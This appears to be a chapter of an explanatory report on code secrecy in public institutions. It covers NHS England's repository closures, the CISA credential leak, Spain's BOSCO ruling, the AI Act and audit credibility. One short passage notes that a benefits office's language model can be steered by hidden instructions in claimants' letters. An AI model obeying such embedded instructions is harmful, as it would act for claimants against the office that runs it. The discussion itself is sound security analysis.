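Secrecy matters more if the office repairs vulnerabilities slowly. Suppose an attacker needs *A* months on average to find a new vulnerability, and the office needs *R* months on average to find and repair it. If each side has a constant, independent chance of finishing on any given day, the probability that the attacker finishes first is

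*R*/(*A* + *R*)

With invented figures, in which publication cuts the attacker's search from eight months to two, the probabilities are:

| | Secret code (*A* = 8) | Public code (*A* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow office (*R* = 6) | 43% | 75% |
| Fast office (*R* = 1) | 11% | 33% |

Secrecy helps both offices, but the fast office with public code is safer than the slow one with secret code. Publication can also bring in outsiders who report vulnerabilities, which would reduce *R*. The probability depends only on the ratio of *R* to *A*, so if publication makes attackers four times as fast, the slow office stays as safe as before only if outside help makes it four times as fast too. If publication cuts the attacker's search from 8 months to 6, the office can offset that by reducing *R* from 6 months to 4.5.

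### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on secrecy comes from military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught in Paris, wrote that a cipher system should cause no trouble if it falls into the enemy's hands. According to Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is the part to keep secret because an army can change it overnight. Replacing a whole system takes much longer, and too many people know how it works for it to stay secret.

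In the benefits office, the passwords and encryption keys are Kerckhoffs's key, and the program is his system. The repaired search meets his standard, because someone who has read every line of it still needs the right login to open another district's file. The filter for invisible text does not, because it relies partly on claimants not knowing what it looks for. The language model also has no key that would make it ignore instructions in a letter.

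Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy will learn the design, but they don't have to publish it. An office can follow the principle and still keep its code private as an extra obstacle. Unlike a cipher that experts have studied for years, an application with dozens of outside libraries almost certainly contains vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Secrecy may give the owner time to find them, but there is a danger that the owner won't use it.

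### NHS England closes its code

Whether secret code is safer became a public dispute in Britain in 2026. NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, had published much of its software on GitHub, a website where programmers store code in collections called repositories. NHS England's own service standard requires new code to be open and reusable.

An earlier sign of a change came in December 2025, when NHS England took down its policy pages on open source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse (Digital Health News, *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*, 2025). A spokesperson called this a regular clean-up.

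In spring 2026, the non-profit Software Stewardship Lab got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model and used it to find vulnerabilities in open source software that the NHS uses. The lab's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, warned NHS England. According to the health-service journal HSJ (2026), the researchers considered some of the flaws "pretty severe". Harbuz told the journal that the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect services that the public uses.

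On 29 April NHS England sent its staff a guidance note, SDLC-8, that made all repositories private by default from 11 May. Under the note, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, public access would require "an explicit and exceptional need" and formal approval from an engineering board. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption.

NHS England gave two main reasons for restricting public access to its code. The first was that public repositories increase the risk of revealing more than intended, including design decisions, configuration details and context, and that models such as Mythos can take in large amounts of code and draw inferences from it. Two hundred repositories together might show an attacker how the organisation's systems fit together, even if each looks harmless alone. The second was that NHS England wanted time to assess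 the impact of AI. Its spokesperson described the restriction as temporary and promised to keep publishing code where there was a clear need.

Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, told Digital Health News that this was a sensible temporary step. Abed also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and fund a plan to reduce it. A pause makes an organisation safer only if the organisation uses it to fix weaknesses.

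### The critics' replies

Harbuz, whose warning prompted the order, told HSJ that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". If a vulnerability is in a library that thousands of organisations share, attackers can read the library's code whether or not NHS England hides its own. Closing the repositories could still offer some protection by hiding which NHS services use the library.

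Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, then the health service's digital unit, published the fullest criticism on the blog shkspr.mobi. Eden makes four main points:

- Most of the repositories hold data sets, guidance, research tools or page designs that could not realistically lead to a security incident.
- Others have already copied the code. Eden helped to back up every NHS repository, and the licence permits anyone to publish the copies.
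- AI tools can also attack closed systems, by probing websites or analysing compiled programs.
- The NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the public could download it, and the code caused no security incidents despite scrutiny from hostile states.

The strongest argument against closing a repository for safety is that copies of the code may already be public. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026), published on the technology site Hackaday, describes an outsider who keeps a list of withdrawn UK government repositories along with copies that anyone can download. But these copies become outdated, and closing a repository still hides whatever the programmers write afterwards, including any new mistakes.

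The contact-tracing app is weaker evidence because it was a national priority that experts watched closely. A small benefits office's program would get far less attention. Few outsiders might ever check it for vulnerabilities, while an attacker could have an AI model scan it along with thousands of other programs.

The argument about copies also doesn't apply to the benefits office, because the contractor has never published its program and secrecy still hides all of it. An institution in this position has a stronger security case for secrecy than NHS England had, because it can still decide who sees the code.

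### The Government Digital Service replies

On 14 May the UK's technology department and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for online public services, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance doesn't name NHS England, but it mentions recent reports of organisations closing code repositories because of AI and advises against doing so. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026), Eden calls the guidance brutal and notes that such internal disagreements rarely become public.

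GDS accepts part of NHS England's argument. It says that published code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. But it sees the main danger in the vulnerabilities themselves and in slow repair, neither of which publication causes. GDS does not quantify "modestly", although the comparison of *A* and *R* depends on the size of this effect.

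It therefore advises public bodies to keep their code open by default and make exceptions rarely. To keep a repository closed, a team has to write a short threat model that names the attacker, what the attacker would gain from publication, and a realistic path to harm. The exception should be narrow and time-limited, and someone has to reapprove it periodically. NHS England had instead required teams to justify publishing.

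GDS also sets a minimum standard for publishing code and running the system behind it. Each repository must have a named owner, an address for vulnerability reports, automated scanning and deadlines for repairs, and must not contain passwords. A team that can't meet the standard should improve the system or retire it, and may not simply make the code private. Only a system that already meets the standard qualifies for an exception to publishing its code.

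GDS bars systems with weak maintenance and slow repairs from using secrecy, even though it observes that these are the systems where code helps attackers most. It argues that secrecy makes repairs seem less urgent and tends to become permanent, because teams stop preparing their code for outside readers. That worry is reasonable, but a team that finds a critical flaw and needs several days to repair it has a good reason not to publish the code before then. If the code is already public, closing it during the repair may achieve little, and the team would do better to switch off the affected feature.

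Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, agree with GDS and argue that a closure justified by one restricted model will soon be out of date, because models that anyone can download now match the hacking skills of restricted ones within months. This is a good argument against calling the closure temporary, since NHS England can't expect to wait until the threat has passed. But it doesn't show that publication is safe, because if more attackers soon have such models, more of them can search public code for flaws.

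### What NHS England has done since

NHS England did not reverse the order after GDS's advice. Reported counts of closed repositories in mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850, according to Kimmich and John. For scale, a tracker's page on *NHS England* lists 1,287 repositories, 371 of them active.

The most recent account comes from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a campaign group that had opposed the order from the start. In May, its *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argued that closure only limits who can help to find and fix problems. On 23 November, FSFE's *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) found no sign of a reversal. At least 152 repositories in four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September, and about a third had done so since May. They included code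 for vaccinations, screening and health statistics.

Some of these repositories may have moved or become obsolete, so the count doesn't prove that NHS England closed all of them for security. But it suggests that a restriction announced as temporary was still growing six months later. Kimmich and John point out that NHS England had published no threat model when it issued the order. Eden had asked for the internal discussions under freedom of information law, and the request was still pending in September. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether NHS England used the time to repair anything.

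GDS could advise NHS England but had little power to make it comply. Kimmich and John note that NHS England has considerable operational independence and that enforcement of GDS standards is inconsistent. Other parts of government kept publishing their code. In September the housing ministry opened the code of the system it uses to manage data on Homes for Ukraine, a scheme for housing refugees. Stevens (2026) explains in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source* that the ministry publishes code by default but may keep some private for security. Publishing the code does not make the refugees' data public, because the two are separate.

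### The "Private CISA" leak

Some of the fear of publishing source code is about exposing credentials (passwords, access keys and the like). On 13 November 2025, a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA", which stayed online until 15 May 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site on computer crime, reports that the contractor had turned off GitHub's built-in protection against publishing credentials.

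The repository held 844 megabytes of data. One file contained administrators' credentials for three government cloud servers, and another listed usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems in plain text. According to the agency's own review, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, the contractor had copied CISA's code for building and deploying software, and the credentials with it, to a personal account to set up cloud infrastructure.

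The security firm GitGuardian noticed the repository in May. Its article *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* describes how the firm had to contact a journalist and several partners to reach the right people. One of the firm's researchers told KrebsOnSecurity that nine automated alerts had already gone unanswered. CISA then took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many other credentials. The agency found no sign that anyone had used them outside its own systems, and credited detailed logs for that conclusion.

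The leaked files contained both passwords and program logic, which call for different responses. A leaked password works for anyone who has it, however well the software is written, but its owner can cancel it and issue a new one, as Kerckhoffs wanted for keys. Leaked program logic gives an attacker access only if it contains a flaw the attacker can reach, but its owner can't replace it quickly.

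Private repositories are a poor place for passwords too. One of the leaked CISA keys gave full access to every repository in one of the agency's GitHub organisations, including the private ones, and it still worked on 20 May, five days after the leak went offline. If an agency had kept passwords in those private repositories, the key would have exposed them along with the secret code. GDS's guidance assumes that teams never put credentials in any repository, public or private.

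The benefits office made a smaller version of this mistake when it left a database password in its code's history. The office shouldn't publish that history until it has changed the password. After that, the old password is useless, and the office can no longer cite it as a reason for secrecy.

### When people could game the score

An institution may also fear that people will use the code to cheat the system without exploiting a vulnerability. If a program scores claims for fraud risk, someone who knows the formula can adjust a false claim until the program, working as intended, gives it a low score. The UK's rules, which Eden quotes, favour open code but allow teams to keep anti-fraud code closed.

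From the 1990s, Colombian municipalities interviewed households, and a formula turned the answers about housing, education and possessions into a poverty score that decided who qualified for social programmes. The formula was a simple rule-based program, not an AI system. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found that a suspicious number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off, a change that coincided with the release of the formula to local officials. The change was larger where elections for mayor were more closely contested, which suggests that politicians were helping voters to qualify.

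The argument for secrecy is sound when people can change what the program measures without changing the underlying facts, nobody checks the answers properly, and the rule isn't already known. The Colombian interviews met all three conditions until the formula became public. An income limit for a benefit usually doesn't meet them, because the law states the limit and the office can check payslips. Honest claimants also need to know the limit to apply.

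Secrecy may not protect a threshold for long. Suppose a benefits office gives extra checks to every claim with a monthly rent above a secret figure between 500 and 1,500 euros. If a fraud ring can tell which claims get the extra checks, for instance because the office asks for more documents, it can submit a claim with a rent of 1,000 euros first and halve the remaining range with each claim. After seven claims, it knows the threshold to within 8 euros.

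Random checks are harder to game. If the office also checks 5% of all claims at random, a ring that submits 50 false claims has a 92% chance that at least one is checked (1 − 0.95^50). The office could publish the rule and keep only the random draw secret, much as Kerckhoffs argued that only a cipher's key should need to be secret. A trained model that looks for subtle patterns of fraud is harder to protect this way because nobody can reduce it to one published rule, so it is more reasonable to keep its weights and most predictive inputs confidential.

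### Showing the code to one vetted auditor

GDS and NHS England were arguing about whether to publish source code. The benefits office faces a different choice if a state audit office asks to read the program in confidence.

| Argument for secrecy | Against publication | Against showing one vetted auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Code shortens an attacker's search | Strong for code that nobody has published before, weaker where copies exist | Applies only if the code leaks from the auditor |
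| AI makes code cheap to read | Anyone can scan it | The auditor might upload it to an outside AI service, which the office can forbid |
| Repairs are slow | A good reason to delay publication until the team has repaired known serious flaws | Weak, because the auditor can help to decide what to repair first |
| The code contains passwords | Decisive until the office changes them | Also a reason to change them first |
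| People could game a score | Sound under the three conditions above | Applies only if the auditor gains from the result or tells someone who does |

Colombia's formula reached only local officials, but that was enough to let people manipulate the scores. Controlled access is therefore safe only if the people who get it have no stake in the scores. A state auditor normally has no stake, but an expert for the claimants' association might have clients with claims before the office, so the office could reasonably ask for someone without such clients to examine the fraud score. This objection is much weaker for the code that controls access to case files, because knowing those rules doesn't help anyone qualify.

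The main remaining risk is a breach of the auditor's own security. An honest auditor can lose a laptop or fall for a fraudulent email, and a firm that audits twenty offices may hold the code of all twenty. Its draft report is an even better target, because it lists the vulnerabilities the auditor has already confirmed. The CISA contractor also had permission to see the agency's code, so vetting people doesn't guarantee they will handle it carefully.

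But the office already takes this risk with everyone who can read the program. Suppose twelve people at the office and the contractor can read it, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11.4%. Adding an auditor with the same 1% chance raises it to 12.2%. These percentages are invented, and a careless auditor could add far more risk, but the office should compare the risk with an auditor to the risk it already takes without one. Publishing the code would make disclosure certain.

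The office can apply GDS's test for exceptions to an audit, although GDS wrote it for decisions about publishing code. The attacker here is someone who breaks into the auditor's computer and uses what is stored there to cause harm. If the auditor reads the program on the office's own machine and takes no copy, the attacker would find little more than the auditor's notes and report. An office that still refuses access should be able to name the safeguard that the auditor failed to offer.

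## What the law says about outside access to public-sector source code

Whether a public institution has to justify withholding its code depends on the country and on who is asking. Citizens can use freedom of information law, regulators have their own powers, and trade agreements protect some foreign suppliers. In a case about a program called BOSCO, Spanish courts spent years considering the argument that disclosure would help attackers.

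### Seven years of requests and appeals

BOSCO decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on household electricity bills. It is a rule-based program and contains no trained model. Programmers translated the legal conditions on income, family size and so on into instructions. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and the program checks them against government data and returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the result. Applicants who fail aren't told which condition they didn't meet.

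On 17 September 2018, Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's source code, technical specification and test results. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recalls that in 2019 it reported that BOSCO's errors were keeping eligible people from getting the discount. Civio told the courts that the program had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require.

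The final judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), sets out how each body had treated the request.

| Date | Body | View of the security argument | Decision on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2019 | Transparency Council, which handles information requests | Rejected it, because the ministry had barely argued it | Refused, to protect intellectual property |
| 30 December 2021 | Central administrative court | Accepted it | Refused |
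| 30 April 2024 | Audiencia Nacional, on appeal | Accepted it | Refused |
| 11 September 2025 | Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court | Found that the public interest in access outweighed it | Ordered the state to give Civio access |

The Transparency Council did make the ministry hand over the specification and the test cases. The first court thought these documents were enough to show how BOSCO worked, and dismissed Civio's claims of errors as unfounded. But the specification could be correct even if programmers made a mistake when coding the rule for widows.

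### The evidence that disclosure was dangerous

The lower courts relied on two documents. One was a December 2019 report by the head of the IT unit that ran BOSCO, who warned that an attacker could study the code to find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw still unknown to the defenders and their software suppliers. Staff would have trouble noticing the attack, and no patch would exist. The attacker could then read or change applicants' data, including records of disability and gender-based violence. They could also try to reach other databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or impersonate the ministry.

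The Audiencia Nacional called this report conclusive. It was relevant, since the unit knew the system well and its head answered questions in court. But the report's author was defending a system that their own unit managed. The passages quoted in the judgment also describe what an attacker could do after breaking in, with little about how BOSCO's code would make the break-in possible. Attackers can also find zero-day vulnerabilities in closed-source programs.

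The other document was an opinion from the National Cryptologic Centre, a state body that advises on information security. The centre concluded that revealing source code objectively increases the severity of the vulnerabilities in any application. It also said that if the application handles classified or sensitive information, knowledge of the code raises the risk that an attack will affect national security, public security or citizens' safety. The first claim is imprecise, because publication makes a flaw easier to find but doesn't change the damage it can do. The centre was right that an attack can do more harm when the application handles sensitive data.

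The Audiencia Nacional also held that Civio had failed to disprove the danger, and pointed out that Civio could have offered evidence of its own. Civio could challenge the general reasoning, and its published case files include a list of questions for the author of the centre's opinion. But without reading BOSCO's code, no outside expert could show that it was free of exploitable flaws.

### Why the security argument failed

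The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the finding that access to the code created a risk, because this type of appeal excludes questions of fact, but it could review what the lower court, the Audiencia Nacional, had concluded from that finding. Spain's transparency law allows limits on access only if they are justified, proportionate and suited to the particular case. The Audiencia Nacional had not weighed the risk against the public interest.

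The judges then used the Cryptologic Centre's opinion against the ministry. They reasoned that if disclosure increases the danger for *any* application, the risk is inherent in all access to source code. If institutions could refuse access on this ground alone, they could refuse every request, and the right to information would have no effect for software. The judges therefore held that the inherent risk alone could not justify refusing access.

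They then assessed the particular risks and found that the state had not described them sufficiently. They also considered the risks confined to a narrow operation, noting that the state's own lawyers had called BOSCO merely auxiliary. Against these risks, they weighed the program's effect on people at risk of energy poverty, the lack of reasons for its refusals, and the potential for an automated error to recur in every similar case.

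The judges also observed that disclosure might improve security. Institutions that expect outside readers have a reason to write code more carefully, and independent experts may find flaws that staff missed. Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, even though it dealt with sensitive matters.

The argument about inherent risk is the strongest part of this reasoning because it holds even if everything in the centre's opinion is true. The point about better security is weaker because the court presented it only as a possibility, and because Radar COVID, like the NHS's contact-tracing app, is weak evidence about programs that few experts examine. The danger may also have extended beyond BOSCO. The lower courts had heard that the program was connected to tax and social security databases, which may interest an attacker more than the discount.

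Under the ruling, an institution can still win with a better security argument. If the ministry had shown that a specific function of BOSCO allowed access to tax records and would take two months to repair, the judges could have weighed that risk. However, it would have supported only a two-month delay, not a permanent refusal. The UK Government Digital Service has a similar test for keeping a repository closed, which requires a realistic path to harm and a time limit.

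Civio asked the judges to disregard the state's security argument because the Transparency Council had already rejected it. The judges refused, holding that the state may defend a decision in court with arguments that the council rejected or never heard. A requester who defeats a security argument before an information authority may therefore have to do so again in court, against new expert evidence.

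### Copyright and trade secrets

The ministry's other main defence was copyright. Civio first argued that because BOSCO applied the law to each applicant, it was in effect an official act, which Spanish copyright law doesn't protect. The judges disagreed, and at the hearing Civio accepted that copyright covered the program. But the judges held that the risk of unauthorised use alone did not justify refusing access.

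Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The judges considered this purpose much weaker for BOSCO, because the state had created the program itself, under a legal duty and for public ends, and was not competing in a market. They also listed ways to reduce the risk of misuse:

- a ban on sharing the code or using it for other purposes without permission
- an explicit warning that the recipient is liable for breaking that ban
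- a signed undertaking to make only limited use of the code
- a duty of confidentiality.

The court proposed these safeguards to prevent commercial misuse and did not mention them when it discussed security. They would also help with security, since a recipient who keeps the code confidential is less likely to pass it to an attacker. The order includes none of these conditions, and it gives Civio access without requiring the state to publish anything.

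The benefits office would have a stronger copyright argument than the ministry had, because its contractor wrote the assistant commercially and may want to sell it to other offices. The contractor could also claim the code is a trade secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects secret information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A clever method for reading damaged payslips might qualify, but a routine check of whether a caseworker may open a file probably wouldn't, since any competitor could write one. The directive also leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to the public or to authorities in the public interest, so calling something a trade secret doesn't settle whether an auditor may see it.

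The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in February 2025, in a case about automated credit scoring by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. The court held that this entitles them to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This right applies more clearly to BOSCO than to the benefits assistant, because a caseworker edits and signs the assistant's drafts. As the Spanish judges noted, the right doesn't include access to source code.

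### The missing supervisors

The Tribunal Supremo gave special importance to Spain's lack of an independent authority to check that such programs work correctly. Apart from going to court, citizens could scrutinise the programs effectively only by getting access to the algorithm or the source code.

If an independent authority had read the code and could order repairs, an institution might use the court's reasoning to argue that a group such as Civio no longer needed to see it. That would weaken the case for access but not necessarily defeat it, because the judges also relied on citizens' right to know how the state makes decisions about them. An in-house audit wouldn't support the same argument, because the court wanted supervision independent of the administration.

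### What Civio has received

Civio reported in its review of 2025 that it was still waiting for the state to hand over the code at the end of the year, more than three months after the judgment, and made enforcement a goal for 2026. It had announced no handover on its English-language *News* page by August 2026, but this is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the newest item there dated from November 2025. Civio also reports no findings from the code on its page about the case. Nobody outside the government has therefore publicly confirmed or ruled out further errors in BOSCO, or shown whether its code contains the vulnerabilities that the ministry feared.

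Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had failed to comply with between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. An institution that loses in court can still keep its code secret for a long time, and the program may have changed by the time it complies.

### How far the ruling reaches

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* states that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent. The judgment itself is more cautious about source code, stating that transparency may "on occasion" require access to it so that people can check whether the program follows the law. A Spanish commentary, *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025), discusses whether the law should accept opacity by default or impose absolute transparency. The judges chose neither, and future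 cases will depend on how judges weigh the interests involved.

The ruling would also help less with an AI system. BOSCO's code contains the whole decision rule, so a reader can compare it line by line with the regulations. Someone reading the benefits office's code could find the faulty permission check, but not the reason the model recommended refusing a claim.

Spain's transparency law covers content that a public body holds and that it made or acquired in the course of its work. It should cover the benefits office's standing instructions to the model, subject to the usual limits. It probably doesn't cover the model's weights, which the office never had. If the contractor keeps the only copy of the program, the law may not cover the source code either, unless the contract entitles the office to a copy.

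### The Netherlands and France

A Dutch court reached the opposite result in a case about Debat Direct, an app for watching debates in the lower house of parliament, ruling that the app's code should stay closed. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes how Jos van den Oever, a volunteer for the campaign group, could not run the app on his own devices and asked parliament for the code.

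Spain and the Netherlands may disagree less than the results suggest. BOSCO determines whether a poor household gets help, while Debat Direct only shows video, so the Spanish judges' approach would have found much less public interest in reading the Dutch app's code. The Dutch result still shows that the Spanish approach isn't a common European rule. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to the documents of EU institutions, but national law mostly determines what a town council or a benefits office must disclose.

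France has a clearer law than Spain. Its Digital Republic Law of 2016 treats source code as a government document that officials must release in certain circumstances. French courts have still sometimes blocked access, as FSFE notes. In 2019 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against a student union that wanted the algorithms a university used to sort applications, because a special rule for university admissions allowed only applicants to request such information. The next year, the country's Constitutional Council required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round. The public can use these criteria to learn what a program should take into account, but not to check whether it does so correctly.

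### When a regulator can demand code under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates the kind of supervisor that the Spanish judges found missing, at least for some systems. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the act. The act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. The benefits assistant would probably count as high-risk, though the contractor might argue that it only does preparatory work for the caseworker.

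An authority can normally see a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. Article 74(13) adds access to the source code, but the authority must give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

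The requirements in the first condition include cybersecurity, logging and human oversight, so the authority can request code for security reasons. Under the second condition, it can do so only as a last resort. In the benefits office, the authority would first read the documentation and test whether a caseworker can obtain another district's file. If it could not tell from the drafts or logs which files the model had received, it could argue that testing was insufficient and request the code that runs the search.

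This order of work suits flaws that leave some trace in a test. It works less well for the old password in the code's history, because no test would give the authority reason to suspect it. The act also doesn't define source code. A provider could dispute whether the term covers earlier versions of the program or the standing instructions, so the authority should name them in its request.

Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, explicitly including source code, as well as public and national security. The authority may request only the data it strictly needs, must keep that data secure, and must delete it when no longer necessary. An institution would therefore find it hard to argue that giving the authority the code amounts to publishing it.

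These duties also limit what other outsiders can learn. The claimants' association can complain to the authority about the assistant, but the act gives it no right to read the code, and the authority can't simply pass on a copy. The association might learn that the authority found the system compliant but not see the evidence.

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, and Article 74 since 2 August 2026. However, the first condition for obtaining source code under Article 74(13) depends on the high-risk requirements, which amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed. For benefits and the other uses listed in the act's Annex III, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, an authority has little basis for requesting code under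 Article 74(13).

Systems already in use may have longer to comply. The act generally covers older high-risk systems only after a significant change to their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office launched its assistant in 2025 and never changed its design significantly, a regulator might have to wait until August 2030 to demand the code. Replacing the language model could bring that date forward if it counts as a significant change.

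BOSCO would probably remain outside the act, which doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Such programs are the easiest for an outsider to check by reading the code, but they will have no supervisor under this law. Applicants who want to check one will still depend on transparency law and the courts.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding the source code of foreign software. Software companies wanted these clauses because a government could require their code as a condition of entering its market and then leak it to local competitors. The clauses also affect auditors, because a broad ban on demanding code applies even when a government only wants to check the program.

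A current example is Article 207 of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which bars each side from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code owned by a person or company from the other. If the benefits office is in the EU and its contractor is British, the article and its exceptions would work roughly as follows.

| Exception in Article 207 | What it could mean for the benefits office |
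|---|---|
| The owner gives access voluntarily on commercial terms, for example in a public purchase | The office can ask for inspection rights in the contract |
| A court or administrative tribunal requires access | A judge could order disclosure in a dispute over a claim |
| A competition authority requires access to remedy a distortion of competition | Of little use for a security audit |
| A regulator requires access under laws on the public safety of users online, with safeguards against disclosure | Useful only if the regulator can present the audit as a matter of online safety |
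| General and security exceptions apply to certification procedures | An official certifier may be able to examine the code |

A request under Article 74(13) of the AI Act doesn't clearly match anything on this list. The authority is a regulator and has to keep the code confidential, but it would be checking whether a benefits system complies with product rules, which is not obviously about users' safety online. The EU could rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect public order, but a British supplier could contest that. Even if the challenge failed, it could delay an inspection.

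The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bans governments from requiring source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software, but it lets regulators and courts obtain the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This exception covers an inquiry into a suspected break-in at a benefits office more clearly than Article 207 does. A law that required every supplier to submit its code each year, even when no one suspected a problem, would be harder to defend as a specific inspection.

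Governments are less united than they were behind the source-code clauses in trade agreements. The United States withdrew its support for them in negotiations at the World Trade Organization in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home. The July 2024 text on electronic commerce from those talks contains no source-code clause. The clauses in existing agreements still bind the countries that signed them.

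For most public institutions, these clauses are a weak reason to refuse an auditor. They protect foreign owners, so they would not have helped the Spanish government with BOSCO, which it owned. They also don't stop a supplier from agreeing to an inspection. If the benefits office cites the EU–UK agreement to turn away state auditors, they can ask whether it ever asked its British contractor for inspection rights, which Article 207 expressly allows the contractor to grant.

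## How far an in-house audit can be believed when outsiders cannot see the code

If the benefits office turns away state auditors, the public can judge the assistant only by the one-page summary of the in-house audit. How far people should believe a summary that mentions no serious flaws depends on how likely the office would be to publish it even if the assistant had a serious flaw.

### Why a clean report can be wrong

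In-house auditors may miss a flaw, as even expert public bodies sometimes do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that NIST tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and started only after outside researchers had published an audit. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men. That was a flaw in accuracy, not security, but a security team's test plan can have the same kind of gap. Keeping the code secret doesn't make the office's own team miss more, because the team can read it, but it does keep out people who might notice what the team missed.

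Auditors may also find a flaw and feel discouraged from reporting it, even if nobody orders them to keep quiet. An auditor who knows that the director promised a trouble-free launch might rate the risk of the search across districts as medium instead of high. *Outsider Oversight* takes its examples from companies. Google dismissed AI researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Managers in a public office also have reputations to protect, even though they have no product to sell. Secrecy makes it safer for an auditor to leave out a flaw, because outside experts cannot inspect the code later, find the same flaw and ask why it was not reported.

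Finally, managers may edit the report or withhold it. Raji and colleagues mention the hiring-software company HireVue, which had a consultancy audit its product and controlled the release of the results. Conflicting accounts of the audit followed. Code secrecy makes this problem worse than the other two, because no reader can compare the edited report with the program. Opening the code would solve only part of the problem. An expert who found a flaw in the program would also need the auditors' evidence file to tell whether the auditors had missed it or a manager had cut it from the report.

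Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't find internal AI audits credible, partly because organisations conduct them so differently and partly because they rarely communicate the results. An office could address both problems without disclosing its source code.

### What in-house auditors do better

The office's own auditors have more access than most outsiders and know the service better. A hired tester might not notice that a draft decision leaves out a disabled claimant's extra allowance.

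In-house auditors are usually faster, too, because an external auditor may spend weeks negotiating access before starting. The in-house team also stays after the report is finished, so it can keep asking the contractor about a repair until the problem is fixed. Managers can still overrule the team, however.

These advantages make the assistant safer, but they don't give outsiders much reason to believe that it is safe. If the team finds a flaw and gets it repaired without telling anyone outside, claimants are better protected but don't know it.

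### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose 1,000 public bodies run similar assistants, and 300 of the assistants have a serious flaw. An outsider who knows nothing else about a particular assistant should put the chance that it has a serious flaw at 30%. Suppose also that each body's own auditors have an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one, and never report one that isn't there. These figures are invented.

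Suppose 1,000 public bodies each audit their own AI system, and 300 of the systems have a serious flaw. The auditors find the flaw in 240 of these systems and miss it in 60. If they report everything they find, 760 bodies publish a clean report, 700 with sound systems and 60 with missed flaws. The chance that a system with a clean report has a serious flaw is 60/760, or about 8%.

If only half of the findings reach the published report, another 120 flawed systems get a clean report. The chance that a system with a clean report is flawed then rises to 180/880, or about 20%.

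| Share of findings reported | Clean reports | Of these, flawed | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 760 | 60 | 8% |
| Half | 880 | 180 | 20% |
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

In general, if *q* is the chance of a flaw before the audit, *d* the chance that the auditors find it and *r* the chance that they report what they find, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

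*q*(1 − *dr*)/(1 − *qdr*)

How much an audit reassures outsiders depends only on the product of *d*, the share of flaws the team finds, and *r*, the share of its findings it reports. A team that finds 80% of flaws and reports half of them gives outsiders the same reassurance as a team that finds 40% and reports them all. The claimants' association can't tell from the report which kind of team did the audit.

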